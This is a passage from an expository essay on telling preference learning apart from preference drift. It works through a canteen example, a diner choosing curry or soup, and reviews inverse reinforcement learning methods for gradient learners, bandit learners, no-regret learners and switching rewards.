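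The menus also have to be varied, unlike those of a canteen that always serves the same two dishes at the same prices. People's earlier choices can further limit which menus they face later. For example, when parents choose a school with a cheap after-school programme, an analyst never sees what they would do without one. Frick and colleagues point out that lotteries can fill this gap. If the school allots its places at random, some of the parents who wanted it end up elsewhere, and the analyst can see what they choose there.

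Correct expectations matter as much here as they did with beliefs. The model with foresight assumes that people know how their tastes or information may change, and that they judge future meals by the tastes they will have then, so they never want fewer options. The sophisticated Ruth of the consumer-theory example doesn't fit this model, because she judges next month by this month's tastes and would pay to hold herself to her original plan.

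A further problem is that Ruth learns about the curry by eating it, while the basic model assumes that people's choices don't affect what they later know or want. Frick and colleagues extend the model to cover habits and experimentation, but the analyst then also needs a record of what each person consumed.

### Why one person's history seldom settles it

With only Ruth to watch, the manager has no shares to compare. Suppose Ruth reports how likely she thinks it is that the curry is the better dish for her, and her answer goes from 0.1 to 0.9. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, discusses a theorem that Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 for a single prior and posterior. Under the theorem, some piece of evidence could justify the change if and only if the posterior is at most a constant times the prior, which is the same bound as Molavi's. A constant of 9 is enough for Ruth,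 so she could have learned something that justified the change. She needn't be able to describe what she learned, since Huttegger uses the theorem to represent learning from experiences that the learner can't put into words.

The constant also implies that Ruth can't have given the evidence more than a 1/9 chance beforehand, or she would have started with a higher prior. If she is well calibrated, a change this large should happen at most one time in nine. Such a change is some evidence against learning, but events with a one-in-nine chance are common. The chance of ten people with separate questions all going from 0.1 to 0.9 would be at most one in about 3.5 billion.

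A steady climb isn't necessarily stronger evidence against Bayesian updating than a single jump. Suppose Ruth's answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in eight weekly steps of 0.1. If bad news would have sent her to 0 each time, the chance of the first rise was 0.1/0.2, the chance of the second was 0.2/0.3, and so on. The chance of all eight was then 1/9, the same as for a single jump from 0.1 to 0.9. If bad news would only have lowered her answer by 0.1, each rise had a chance of one half, and the chance of all eight was 1/256. The manager can't tell from Ruth's answers which figure is right, because they don't show what Ruth would have believed if the news had been bad.

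Huttegger extends the theorem to all the posteriors a person might reach, and shows that the prior must be a weighted average of them. To test Ruth against this condition, the manager would have to ask her in week one what she might come to prefer, since fifty receipts couldn't show that she violates it. If she said that the soup was the better dish for her in January, but that she would certainly want the curry by March whatever she found out, she couldn't be a Bayesian learning about a fixed taste.

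## Recovering a fixed reward by assuming a learning rule

Bayes' rule ruled out little in Ruth's case because the manager didn't know what evidence Ruth had expected. A researcher can get further by specifying exactly how Ruth's experiences change her choices. Each change in her choices then contains information about what she wants, and her record alone may be enough to recover her reward.

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that this idea is as old as inverse reinforcement learning. In 1998, Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could determine a reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

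### A learner who follows a gradient

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that a learner adjusts her policy in steps, each along the gradient, which is the direction that raises her expected reward fastest. Many successful learning algorithms work this way, and there is some evidence that human learning is similar.

Suppose that d adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, describe the policy, and that the reward is a weighted sum of q features, with weights ω. Write ψ(θ) for the amount of each feature that the learner can expect under her policy, so that her expected reward is ω · ψ(θ). The matrix ∇ψ has d rows and q columns, and shows how much each expected feature changes when each parameter rises slightly. At step t, the parameters change by

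$$\Delta_t = \alpha_t \, \nabla\psi_t \, \omega$$

where the learning rate α sets the size of the step. The matrix depends on the policy and the environment but not on what the learner wants, so an observer who knows the policy and the environment can calculate it. If she also knows the learning rate, only ω is unknown.

Suppose Ruth now makes three choices at each lunch: curry or soup, chilli sauce or none, and crumble or fruit. Her policy has one parameter for each choice, the log odds of taking the first option. The manager thinks Ruth cares about how spicy and how heavy her lunch is. The curry is one unit spicier and one unit heavier than the soup, the sauce adds one unit of spice, and the crumble is one unit heavier than the fruit. If Ruth takes each option half the time and her learning rate is 0.4, the rule becomes

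$$\Delta = 0.1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \omega_{\text{spicy}} \\ \omega_{\text{heavy}} \end{pmatrix}$$

Her log odds then move by 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. The second row gives a weight of 3 for spiciness, and the third gives −1 for heaviness. These weights also match the first row, since 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2. The manager can now tell from one step how much Ruth likes spicy food and dislikes heavy food.

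With more steps, the observer can choose the weights that come closest to explaining all the changes, in the least-squares sense:

$$\hat\omega = \Big(\sum_t \alpha_t^2 \, \nabla\psi_t^{T} \nabla\psi_t\Big)^{-1} \sum_t \alpha_t \, \nabla\psi_t^{T} \Delta_t$$

This works only if the matrix in the first bracket has an inverse. If every spicy option were also equally heavy, the matrix would have no inverse, and the manager could not separate the two weights.

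Jacq and colleagues, who proposed the problem of learning from a learner in 2019, assume that each new policy is better than the last. Ramponi and colleagues assume only that the learner moves in the direction of the gradient, so their model allows for a step so long that it leaves Ruth worse off.

### Counting equations

Ramponi and colleagues use one set of reward weights for every step, so they assume the reward doesn't drift. But we can use their learning rule to compare a fixed reward with one that has new weights at each step.

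Each step gives one equation per policy parameter, so ten steps with three parameters give 30 equations. A fixed reward with two features has 2 unknowns, which leaves 28 equations to test it. A freely drifting reward has 20 unknowns, which leaves 10.

| Features | Equations | Unknowns if the reward is fixed | Unknowns if it drifts freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 30 |
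| 4 | 30 | 4 | 40 |

With three or more features, drift can fit every step exactly if each matrix has full row rank (no row is a combination of the others). The same holds whenever there are at least as many features as parameters. Any change in Ruth's policy then corresponds to some set of weights, so no record could be evidence against free drift.

Suppose her log odds move by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 at the second step. If we ignore the small change in the matrix, the weights for that step are −1 for spiciness and 3 for heaviness, which swaps the two weights from the first step. A drifting reward fits both steps exactly. The best fixed reward gives both features a weight of 1 and predicts changes of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 at each step, so it is off by 0.2 for both the sauce and the crumble each time.

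This poor fit is evidence that at least one of the manager's assumptions is false. Ruth's reward may not be fixed, the manager may have the wrong features or learning rates, or Ruth may not be following the gradient. She may have been copying a colleague's lunches, for example.

A missing feature can also look like drift. Suppose the crumble cost the same as the fruit at the first step and £1 less at the second, and Ruth gets 4 points for each pound she saves. Her second set of changes is then 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. A manager who ignores prices can't explain both steps with fixed weights for spiciness and heaviness. Drifting weights can't explain the second step either, because the last two rows imply a weight of 3 for each feature, which would make the first change 0.6 instead of 0.2. The spare equation lets the manager rule out drift in those two weights. If she had used three features, none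 of them price, freely drifting weights could have fitted the changes and hidden her mistake.

Even the drifting Ruth in this comparison is a learner, since she follows the gradient of her current reward. In the original drift explanation, she has nothing to learn. Her log odds are her current reward gaps (with β = 1), so they can move in any way. Assuming that she follows a gradient excludes that explanation before the manager looks at any data.

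If all 28 spare equations held, the manager would have good evidence for gradient learning with a fixed reward, because we see no obvious reason for changes of taste to follow such an exact pattern. But drift could still explain the same behavior if we assumed that tastes change according to the gradient rule, just as we earlier converted a learner into a drifting agent.

### When the observer sees only behaviour

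The manager sees only the lunches and has to estimate the log odds from them. In this situation, Ramponi and colleagues first estimate each policy by finding the parameters that make the observed actions most likely. They then alternate between estimating the learning rates from the weights and the weights from the learning rates, until both settle.

If the learning rates are unknown, one kind of drift cannot be detected. Suppose Ruth loses interest in lunch, and her weights halve from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. Her choices now change half as fast, just as they would if her reward had stayed the same and her learning rate had halved.

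Estimating the policies also introduces errors. Ramponi and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the weights, and part of that bound shrinks only if the observer sees more behaviour from each policy, however many learning steps she sees. Ruth eats ten lunches a fortnight, so if her probability of choosing curry is 0.5, the manager's estimate of it has a standard error of about 0.16. Her probability moved by 0.15 to 0.25 from one fortnight to the next, so the errors would be about as large as the changes.

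Simulated learners can provide much more data. Ramponi and colleagues tested their method on a grid with five kinds of region, whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the policy parameters and saw enough behaviour, it could recover the weights from one learning step. With only five short runs per policy, using several learning steps made up for the noise, and the part of the error that theory predicts should remain had no visible effect.

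The method also recovered the weights when it had to estimate the policies, including for learners that used Q-learning and other algorithms that don't directly follow this gradient. It then found useful rewards for two simulated robots, although an agent trained on one of these rewards learned more slowly. So the learning rule doesn't always have to be exactly right. But every learner had a single fixed reward, so the tests don't show how the method would handle a reward that changed.

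Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, represent the reward with a neural network, so it need not be a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. But they assume that the agent learns by stochastic gradient steps with a small learning rate, and that the observer knows this rate and sees every state and action. "Non-stationary" in the title refers to the policy, and the reward stays fixed.

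Their method treats each group of consecutive runs as if they came from one policy. A larger group provides more data, but the policy changes more within it. They used groups of 15 for an agent crossing a 7-by-7 grid, where the goal was worth 20 points and the other squares between −5 and −2. A new policy trained on the recovered reward earned an average of 57.8 points, about the same as the 57.5 earned by one trained on the true reward. The average for the recovered reward fell to 46.9 when the network used to estimate the agent's policy was twice as wide as the agent's own. The first 750 of the 5,000 runs were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward.

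These assumptions are reasonable for software, because someone chose its learning rate. The manager would have to estimate Ruth's learning rate from the same lunches.

Another limitation is that a gradient learner stops changing once she reaches her best policy, which leaves an observer with no new changes to learn from. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers a series of learners who each start from a random point, so the observer keeps seeing new changes while trying to track their reward in real time.

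### Why a learner can reveal more than an expert

An expert who eats curry every day shows that she prefers it, but not by how much. A learner's choices can also show how strong her preference is, because she gives up on a bad dish sooner than on one that is almost as good as curry.

Guo and colleagues show how to use this when the observer knows the learner's algorithm. One such algorithm gives each option a score equal to its average reward so far plus an allowance for uncertainty, and always picks the highest score. If Ruth has eaten a dish n times out of T lunches, the allowance is

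$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}$$

Each time she eats a dish, its allowance shrinks, so her choices keep the two scores roughly level. Suppose her enjoyment ranges from 0 to 1, and after 50 lunches she has had 40 curries and 10 soups. The allowances are then 0.44 for the curry and 0.88 for the soup. Since the scores are roughly level, she must have enjoyed the curry about 0.44 more than the soup on average.

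If Ruth explores more eagerly, with allowances twice as large, the same 50 receipts imply a gap of 0.88, so the manager needs to know the rule in some detail. Guo and colleagues replaced the rule with a general formula that uses only how many times the learner tried each option. They showed that its estimates need not converge to the true gaps, however long the record is.

They also prove a limit that applies to any algorithm and any method of estimation. The error for an option can't in general shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner is expected to try it. To halve her error about the soup, the manager would need to see Ruth eat it four times as often. If a learner quickly settles on the best dish, she misses out on little reward, but the manager learns little about the other dishes. Their estimators achieve the best possible rate for the algorithm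 above and for one that drops options once they look clearly worse. Both results assume that each option's average reward doesn't drift.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) compares learners with experts in problems where an action can affect later ones. Both choose actions by softmax, but the experts know the environment fully, while the learners use estimates that start at zero. The observer simulates a copy of the learner for each candidate reward. She works out what the learner would have received so far under that reward, uses this to update the copy's estimates, and calculates how likely the copy was to take the learner's next action.

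In their simplest example, one action usually produces an apple and the other usually produces a banana. As the link between action and fruit gets noisier, an expert's choices reveal less about which fruit she prefers, and if both actions are equally likely to produce either fruit, they reveal nothing. But a learner doesn't know that her actions make no difference, so if she gets an apple and repeats the action, she probably likes apples. Suppose β is 2, and her estimate for the action rises to 1 after a fruit she likes and falls to −1 after one she doesn't. She repeats the action 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. If she repeats it after an apple, the probability that she prefers apples rises from 50% to 88%.

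Giles and Chan then built an environment with four possible rewards that all give an expert exactly the same policy. This is the ambiguity in Cao and colleagues' formula, and no amount of expert behaviour could reveal which of the four was correct. With a learner and β = 5, the observer became almost certain of the correct reward over 500 runs, because the four rewards led the learner to behave differently before it reached the same policy.

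Learners aren't always more informative than experts. On a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible rewards, learners could reveal more when β was 2, but experts revealed more when β was 10. In randomly generated environments, each run by a learner revealed less than a run by an expert, but the learner's runs revealed more in total, and most of that advantage appeared within the first 30 runs. Giles and Chan explain that an expert keeps answering the same very informative question, about what she thinks is best, while a learner answers many different questions about what she has just tried.

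### The wrong model of learning

The observer in these experiments knew the learner's learning rule. Giles and Chan also tested what happens when the observer assumes the wrong rule, using the 5-by-5 grid, where each of the 25 rewards started with a probability of 4%.

When the observer treated a learner as an expert, or an expert as a learner, she gave the true reward a probability barely above 4% after 181 runs. The early runs misled her most. When she mistook a learner for an expert, her inferences improved as the learner began to behave like one, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them.

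Smaller errors in the assumed learning rule made the observer's inference less inaccurate. Giles and Chan used a family of learning rules with a setting λ between 0 and 1, which controls how much the learner relies on the rewards that followed an action rather than on her existing estimates of what comes next. When the true setting was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%, five times the starting probability. This can still leave 80% on the wrong rewards.

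All of these results came from simulations in which β was known and the reward was fixed. Researchers who fit learning rules to animals work with real choices and less certain assumptions. Giles and Chan showed that mistaking learning for settled behaviour can ruin an inference. They never gave the observer an agent whose reward drifted, so their results don't show how badly she would do if she mistook drift for learning.

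### A learner who only has to succeed eventually

We could try to avoid these mistakes by assuming less about how people learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what an observer can infer from two broad kinds of learner, the no-regret learner and the softmax learner whose estimates converge on the true reward. They give both learners a fixed reward, so they again assume that the reward doesn't drift.

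As we saw earlier, an observer can find good options by copying a no-regret learner's last action, if the learner's choices don't affect later ones. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner's total regret over T steps is at most f(T). The observer loses at most 1 on her first guess, and at every later step she loses what the learner lost one step before. Her total loss is therefore at most

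$$1 + f(T)$$

If f(T) grows more slowly than T, her average loss falls to zero. With several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in the current state, and the 1 in the bound becomes the number of states. In Ruth's case, if curry is worth 1 and soup 0, she loses 25 points by choosing soup 25 times, and an observer who copied her would lose at most 26.

But the observer can't in general recover the sizes of the rewards from a no-regret learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner who takes the same action every time. Suppose Ruth has curry every day from the start. She has no regret whether curry is worth 1 and soup 0 or both are worth ½. The straight-line distance between these rewards, (1, 0) and (½, ½), is about 0.71. Whatever the observer predicts, the average error is at least half that distance under at least one of the two rewards, however long the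 observation lasts. The same example shows that the observer can't in general work out the softmax probabilities that the true reward would produce.

This example is extreme because Ruth never tries the soup, but exploring doesn't necessarily help. Guo and colleagues describe a learner who tries options at random for a while, then commits to the one with the best average. She is a no-regret learner if the trial period is the right length, but the time she spends on each option before committing doesn't depend on how good it is. Her choices show which option did best in the trial, but not by how much.

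Economists have nevertheless used no-regret learning to estimate how much people value things. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer bidders' values in auctions for search advertising. They replace the usual assumption of an equilibrium, in which every bidder already responds optimally to the others, with the weaker assumption that bidders are no-regret learners.

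*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applies this method to people in a bidding experiment, considering whole-number values from 1 to 60. The observer knows the bids and how often people click on an advertisement in each position, so for any candidate value she can compare what the bidder earned with what the best fixed bid would have earned. A value that would make the bidder's regret very large is probably wrong. Ruth's receipts at constant prices don't allow this calculation, because they contain nothing to measure her enjoyment against. Varying the prices would give the manager a similar basis for comparison.

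### A softmax learner whose estimates converge

The second kind of learner is more revealing, because softmax gives every option some probability. She keeps choosing inferior options, and how often she chooses them depends on how much worse they are. (She is therefore not a no-regret learner. If Ruth prefers curry by 2.2 points and has soup one day in ten forever, her average regret settles at 0.22 points.)

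Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method is to treat the share of times the learner has chosen each option as if it were a softmax probability. For two dishes, the estimated gap in favour of the curry is

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{\text{number of curries}}{\text{number of soups}}$$

After Ruth's 50 lunches, this estimate is zero, the same wrong answer that standard softmax gave. It improves only because she eventually spends most of her time close to her final policy. If she keeps choosing curry 90% of the time for another 450 lunches, which would take almost two years, she will have had about 430 curries and 70 soups, and the estimate will be 1.8.

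The proof splits the error in the estimated rewards into two parts. With n options, the largest error at step t is, with probability 1 − ε, at most

$$\frac{2}{\beta\kappa_t}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n(T-1)/\varepsilon)}{t-1}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\,\frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}$$

The first part comes from chance in which options the learner picked. The second comes from her mistakes, and f now limits the total error in her estimates. κ is the smallest probability of any option, either in the record so far or under the true reward. Both parts shrink towards zero as the record grows, provided the learner's total error grows more slowly than the number of steps.

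The guarantee may not be useful for a long time. For Ruth after 500 lunches, with κ = 0.1, β = 1 and ε = 5%, the first part of the bound alone allows an error of about 4 points, although the whole gap is only 2.2. The actual error would probably be much smaller. The bound also applies only once the learner has tried every option, which could take most of the record if the menu is long. The observer also has to know β, and has to fix the total of the rewards to remove the arbitrary constant.

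Abdel Sadek and colleagues summarise what they can prove and what they leave open:

| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Converging softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Possible | Conjectured |
| The softmax policy for the true reward | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The size of every reward | Impossible | Possible |

The observer can recover every reward, which gives a weak guarantee for finding the best option. If every estimated reward is within e of the true one, the option with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best. Stronger guarantees are only conjectured. In the case without states, the conjecture is that some method keeps the total error in the softmax policy to the order of β√(nT), with no penalty for options that the learner rarely chooses. A similar conjecture covers environments with several states. Proving either would also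 prove the corresponding result for the best option.

The convergence assumption matters much more than these details if Ruth's taste may be drifting. If her taste changes once and then settles on curry, the share of curries still approaches 90% and the estimate approaches 2.2, which matches her present taste. If she instead alternates each month between preferring soup and preferring curry, each time by 2.2 points, the estimate keeps returning to about zero, although she is never indifferent.

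### Predicting the next choice under either explanation

Copying the last action is less sensitive to drift. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't consider a changing reward, but their argument is easy to adapt. Suppose an agent always takes the best option for her current reward, and the best option changes K times. An observer who copies her last action can be wrong at the first step and after each change, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, her total loss is at most

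$$1 + K$$

If the changes are rare enough for K to grow more slowly than T, her average loss falls to zero, as it does with a no-regret learner. An observer who wants only to predict the agent's current choice can therefore use the same rule without deciding which explanation is true. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) similarly judges predictions by how much the agent would lose by following them, rather than by how close they come to the agent's true values.

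Softmax noise weakens this result. If Ruth picks her current favourite with probability 0.9 and prefers it by 2.2 points, copying her last choice loses an average of 0.22 points a day even when her taste stays the same. The observer could reduce this loss by copying Ruth's most common choice over the past week, but would then be slower to notice a change in her taste.

An observer who needs a single answer for the whole record also has to ask whether the reward was fixed or drifting. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that, for a fixed reward, she can take the option she predicted most often, though this multiplies the bound on her loss by the number of options. Suppose Ruth has soup for 60 lunches and then curry for 40. If the observer predicts each lunch by copying Ruth's previous choice, she gets only the switch wrong, and perhaps the first lunch. She predicted soup most often, so her single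 answer is soup. If Ruth's taste drifted, soup was right for the first 60 lunches and is wrong now. If Ruth was learning that she had preferred curry all along, soup was never right, and the guarantee is loose enough to allow that error.

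## Limiting how a reward may drift

A researcher who doesn't want to assume Ruth's reward is fixed can instead limit how it changes. If her taste can change only once, or only slowly, drift can no longer explain every possible record of her choices, so some records would be evidence against it.

Suppose Ruth's record now covers 20 weeks, or 100 lunches, and the manager divides it into five blocks of 20 lunches. Ruth chose the curry 2, 6, 11, 15 and 18 times in successive blocks.

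### Why a free reward fits everything

The earlier drift explanation fits any record because its reward may change freely from day to day. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, by Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, uses Cao and colleagues' formula with a separate function v for each date, and any choice of these functions gives a reward that fits. The paper's test environment has 25 states, five actions and 50 dates, so there are 6,250 rewards to find. The policy gives only 5,000 independent numbers, which leaves 1,250 free.

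An agent's policy can change while her reward stays fixed. If Ruth has a loyalty card that expires on Friday, she may eat more curry on Thursday than on Monday, although she wants the same things on both days. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover a fixed reward up to a constant from choices that change as a known deadline approaches. The observer must know how much the agent values her final position. The agent must also be able to reach every state in the time available, and her actions must make enough difference to how long she spends in each. But most changing policies don't fit any fixed reward, so the observer may find that no such reward exists.

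### Few switches

Shehab and colleagues look for the reward that switches the fewest times while still explaining the policy, where a switch is a date on which $r_{t+1}$ differs from $r_t$. This problem has a fast exact solution, although problems that involve counting non-zero changes are usually hard to solve exactly. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and works backwards for as long as one fixed reward can explain the policy. When that fails, it places a switch and continues backwards with a new reward.

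No other schedule can have an earlier last switch, because the final stretch is already as long as one reward can explain. The same argument applies to each switch before it, so no schedule can have fewer switches. Several schedules may tie for the fewest switches, and the algorithm returns the one whose switches come earliest.

The proof must also show that the rewards before and after a switch are compatible, because an agent who plans ahead takes later rewards into account. The printed proof adjusts only the last reward in a stretch, so the reward would no longer be fixed within that stretch. We can repair this by adding the same term, v(s) minus the discounted expected value of v in the next state, to every reward in the stretch. This leaves the policy unchanged and can give the stretch any required final value.

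In the experiment, a simulated agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid for 50 steps, and its reward changes five times. The algorithm found all five switches when it was given the exact policy, but it needed about eight million runs when it had to estimate the policy from them. The last column of the table scores how well the estimated stretches matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. All figures are averages over ten rewards.

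| Runs observed | Switches found | Match with the true stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

Eight million runs give an average of 320,000 observations for each state on each date, whereas the manager observes Ruth once a day. With less data, the algorithm found fewer switches than there were, because it accepts any reward that fits the policy within estimation error. A researcher who finds only one switch in a short record therefore can't conclude that the reward changed only once.

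Ruth's record shows how estimation error can make a gradual change look like a single jump. If the manager knew that the probability of curry in the five blocks was exactly 0.1, 0.3, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.9, she would need four switches to fit them. But the manager has only 20 lunches per block. Shehab and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for estimation error, and applying it directly to Ruth's probabilities gives a margin of 0.30 either way at 95% confidence. No single probability fits both the first block (at most 0.40) and the last (at least 0.60), but one switch is enough. The switch could come after the first, second or third block, and the algorithm would place it after the first. The manager would conclude that Ruth's taste jumped in week five and then stayed the same for 16 weeks.

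*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) uses a softer restriction. It allows a new goal at any moment, but its prior makes two actions more likely to serve the same goal if they are close together in time.

### Slow change

Another approach is to penalise large changes. Many models assume that the reward follows a Gaussian random walk, in which each change is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A change of size Δ reduces the log-probability by Δ²/(2σ²), so doubling the change quadruples the penalty.

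This is nearly the opposite of preferring few switches. Suppose that Ruth's reward gap has to move by 4.4 points, either in one jump or in four equal steps:

| Path | Number of changes | Total size | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 4.4 | 1 | 4.4 | 19.4 |
| Four steps of 1.1 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

Counting the changes favours the jump, while adding up their squares favours the steps. Adding up their sizes, which is often used instead of counting because it is easier to compute, favours neither. By choosing a measure, the researcher therefore partly decides, before looking at Ruth's lunches, whether her taste changed suddenly or gradually.

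A larger σ should make sudden changes easier to fit. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* tests this on a simulated agent that heads for a goal but may give up and go home when it hits a barrier. Varying the random-walk setting from 0.01 to 10 made little difference to the rewards that the smooth model recovered. A model with two separate rewards predicted the agent's moves better. However, its method of fitting rewards was also better when each model had only one reward, so sudden switches don't explain all of its advantage.

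### A small set of shared features

A reward may also change often but in only a few ways. When Ruth cared only about spiciness and heaviness, for example, two weights determined her reward for every dish. For 20 dishes over 50 days, such a reward takes 140 numbers (two scores for each dish and two weights for each day), while a reward that can change freely takes 1,000.

If we write the rewards as a matrix with one column per day, the number of features needed is the matrix's *rank*, which is the number of linearly independent columns. Shehab and colleagues look for the lowest-rank matrix that explains the policy, so they don't have to choose the features in advance. Because rank is hard to minimise, they instead minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values (roughly, its size in each independent direction).

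They tested this on an agent whose reward depended on two places, home and water, with weights that followed a random walk. Their method recovered both features more cleanly than an earlier method that assumes a random walk, although the earlier method was given fewer runs because it couldn't handle as many. Many pairs of features fit equally well, so they used the true features to line up the results before comparing them. The manager doesn't know Ruth's true features, so she couldn't do this.

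Their next test didn't need this step. They took rewards learned from the agent's exact policy in an open grid, computed the best policy for each in two altered grids, and measured how well it predicted the agent's behaviour there. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better:

| Reward used | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
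| Random-walk reward | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Single fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward did best of the three estimates in both grids. But with barriers, the random-walk reward did worse than the single fixed one, so allowing for drift doesn't always improve predictions.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that rewards are easier to identify when the features are few and known to the researcher. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) combines fixed features with weights that change over time. Neither restriction limits how fast the weights change. With only soup and curry on the menu, one feature can account for any change in Ruth's preference between them, so a limit on rank does not rule out any such change.

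### A Markov process over rewards

A *Markov process* moves between a few states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* treats each state as a fixed reward and estimates both the rewards and the probabilities of switching between them. Ruth might have one reward that favours soup and another that favours curry, with a 5% chance of switching each day. Unlike the fewest-switches method, this method allows her to return to an earlier reward.

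The weakness is that the process has no memory, so Ruth would be no more likely to tire of soup after 30 bowls than after one. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the fixed switching probabilities with a small neural network that summarises what has happened so far. The paper tests this on a simulated agent that grows more frustrated each time it hits a barrier. The chance of giving up is 15% at the first barrier, 30% at the second and so on, up to 90%, and the count resets after a switch.

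Sheng and colleagues' model, which has memory, predicted held-out behaviour best. The memoryless model predicted it almost as well, but was worse at recovering what the agent wanted after giving up. So two models can predict choices almost equally well and still infer different rewards. The model with memory also predicted the behaviour of mice in a labyrinth better than a model that remembers only a few steps. However, the network as they describe it receives each action before choosing the reward that is supposed to explain it, which may inflate its scores.

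*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* asks whether an observer can keep up with a reward that jumps according to a Markov process she knows nothing about. She updates her estimate by a constant step μ, and the reward jumps at a rate set by η. The analysis, which also appears in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020), covers three cases:

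- If μ is much larger than η, the reward hardly changes while the observer is learning it, and she can treat it as fixed.
- If the two are similar, her estimate follows the current reward and changes direction when it jumps.
- If μ is much smaller than η, she learns an average of the rewards, weighted by how much of the time each one applies.

In the last case, if Ruth alternated between wanting soup and wanting curry, she would again look indifferent. The results are for the limit of very small steps, and don't give the size of the error in a record of a given length. The observer also sees noisy gradients from learning agents, which is far more information than the manager gets from receipts.

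### Comparing models of the five blocks

Each restriction makes the drift explanation simpler, so we can compare how well the versions describe Ruth's record. A model's *log-likelihood* is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed choices. A model with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, can usually reach a higher log-likelihood. A common correction, the Bayesian information criterion, subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. With 100 lunches, that is about 2.3 per parameter.

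| Model of Ruth's probability of curry | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same throughout | 1 | −69.2 | −71.5 |
| A separate value for each block | 5 | −50.2 | −61.7 |
| One switch, after block two | 3 | −54.8 | −61.7 |
| Log odds that rise by the same amount each block | 2 | −50.3 | −54.9 |

The switch model has two probabilities (0.20 before the switch and 0.73 after it) and a switch date. Counting the date as a full parameter is a convention, but the model would still lose, with a score of −59.4, if the date were not counted.

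The steady trend is the best model by a wide margin. It fits almost as well as five separate values and uses only two numbers. If the models were equally likely to begin with, its lead of 6.8 over the next best model would make it about 900 times as likely as that model.

But the manager still doesn't know whether Ruth was learning. With β = 1, her log odds rise by about 1.06 a block, from −2.0 to 2.2. As before, these values can be either her changing reward gap or her changing estimate of a fixed gap, so both explanations have the same log-likelihood.

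The learning explanation has one extra parameter, the true gap, but the choices have the same probability whatever its value. Bayesian averaging over the possible values therefore leaves the score unchanged, and both explanations score −54.9. It would be a mistake to penalize the learning explanation another 2.3 points for the extra parameter. The comparison has selected a curve, but it can't show whether learning or drift produced it.

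### What could separate the explanations

The manager could make progress if she knew something in advance about how people learn. Suppose that other experiments had shown that people correct half of their remaining error every four weeks. Ruth's log odds in block t should then be

$$G - E\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t-1}$$

where G is the true gap and E is her error in the first block. The best fit has a log-likelihood of −51.7 and a score of −56.3, so a steadily drifting reward is about four times as likely. If people correct only a quarter of their error every four weeks, the score is −55.0 and the two explanations are practically tied.

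She must also commit to a specific form of drift, because a taste that changed quickly at first and then more slowly would follow the same curve as the learner, and the scores would be equal again.

She could also find out where a learner's choices should level off. Perhaps Ruth has known both dishes for years at a restaurant, where she orders the curry nine times out of ten. If she likes the canteen's versions as much as the restaurant's, her choices should level off at about 90% curry if she is learning, but go past that level if her taste is drifting steadily, as in the earlier forecasts. Over the next 100 lunches, she would have soup about ten times if she is learning and about once if her taste is drifting. This tests only for steady drift, because a drifting taste can also have a ceiling.

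The clearest evidence would come from testing whether Ruth's choices change with eating curry or with time. Suppose the canteen had stopped serving curry for four weeks after block two. If she learns only by eating it, her estimate should stay the same until it returns, and she would then choose it at about 11 of her next 20 lunches. If her taste drifts with time, it would have kept changing during the break, and she would choose it about 15 times. On average, those 20 lunches would favour the correct explanation by about ten to one.

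If Ruth was acquiring a taste for chilli by eating it, that taste would have stopped growing too. The manager could then serve a badly cooked curry that was just as hot. Ruth's estimate of the curry should fall if she is learning how good it is, but her tolerance for chilli should keep growing. This test works only if the manager assumes from the start that a bad meal can't change what Ruth wants.

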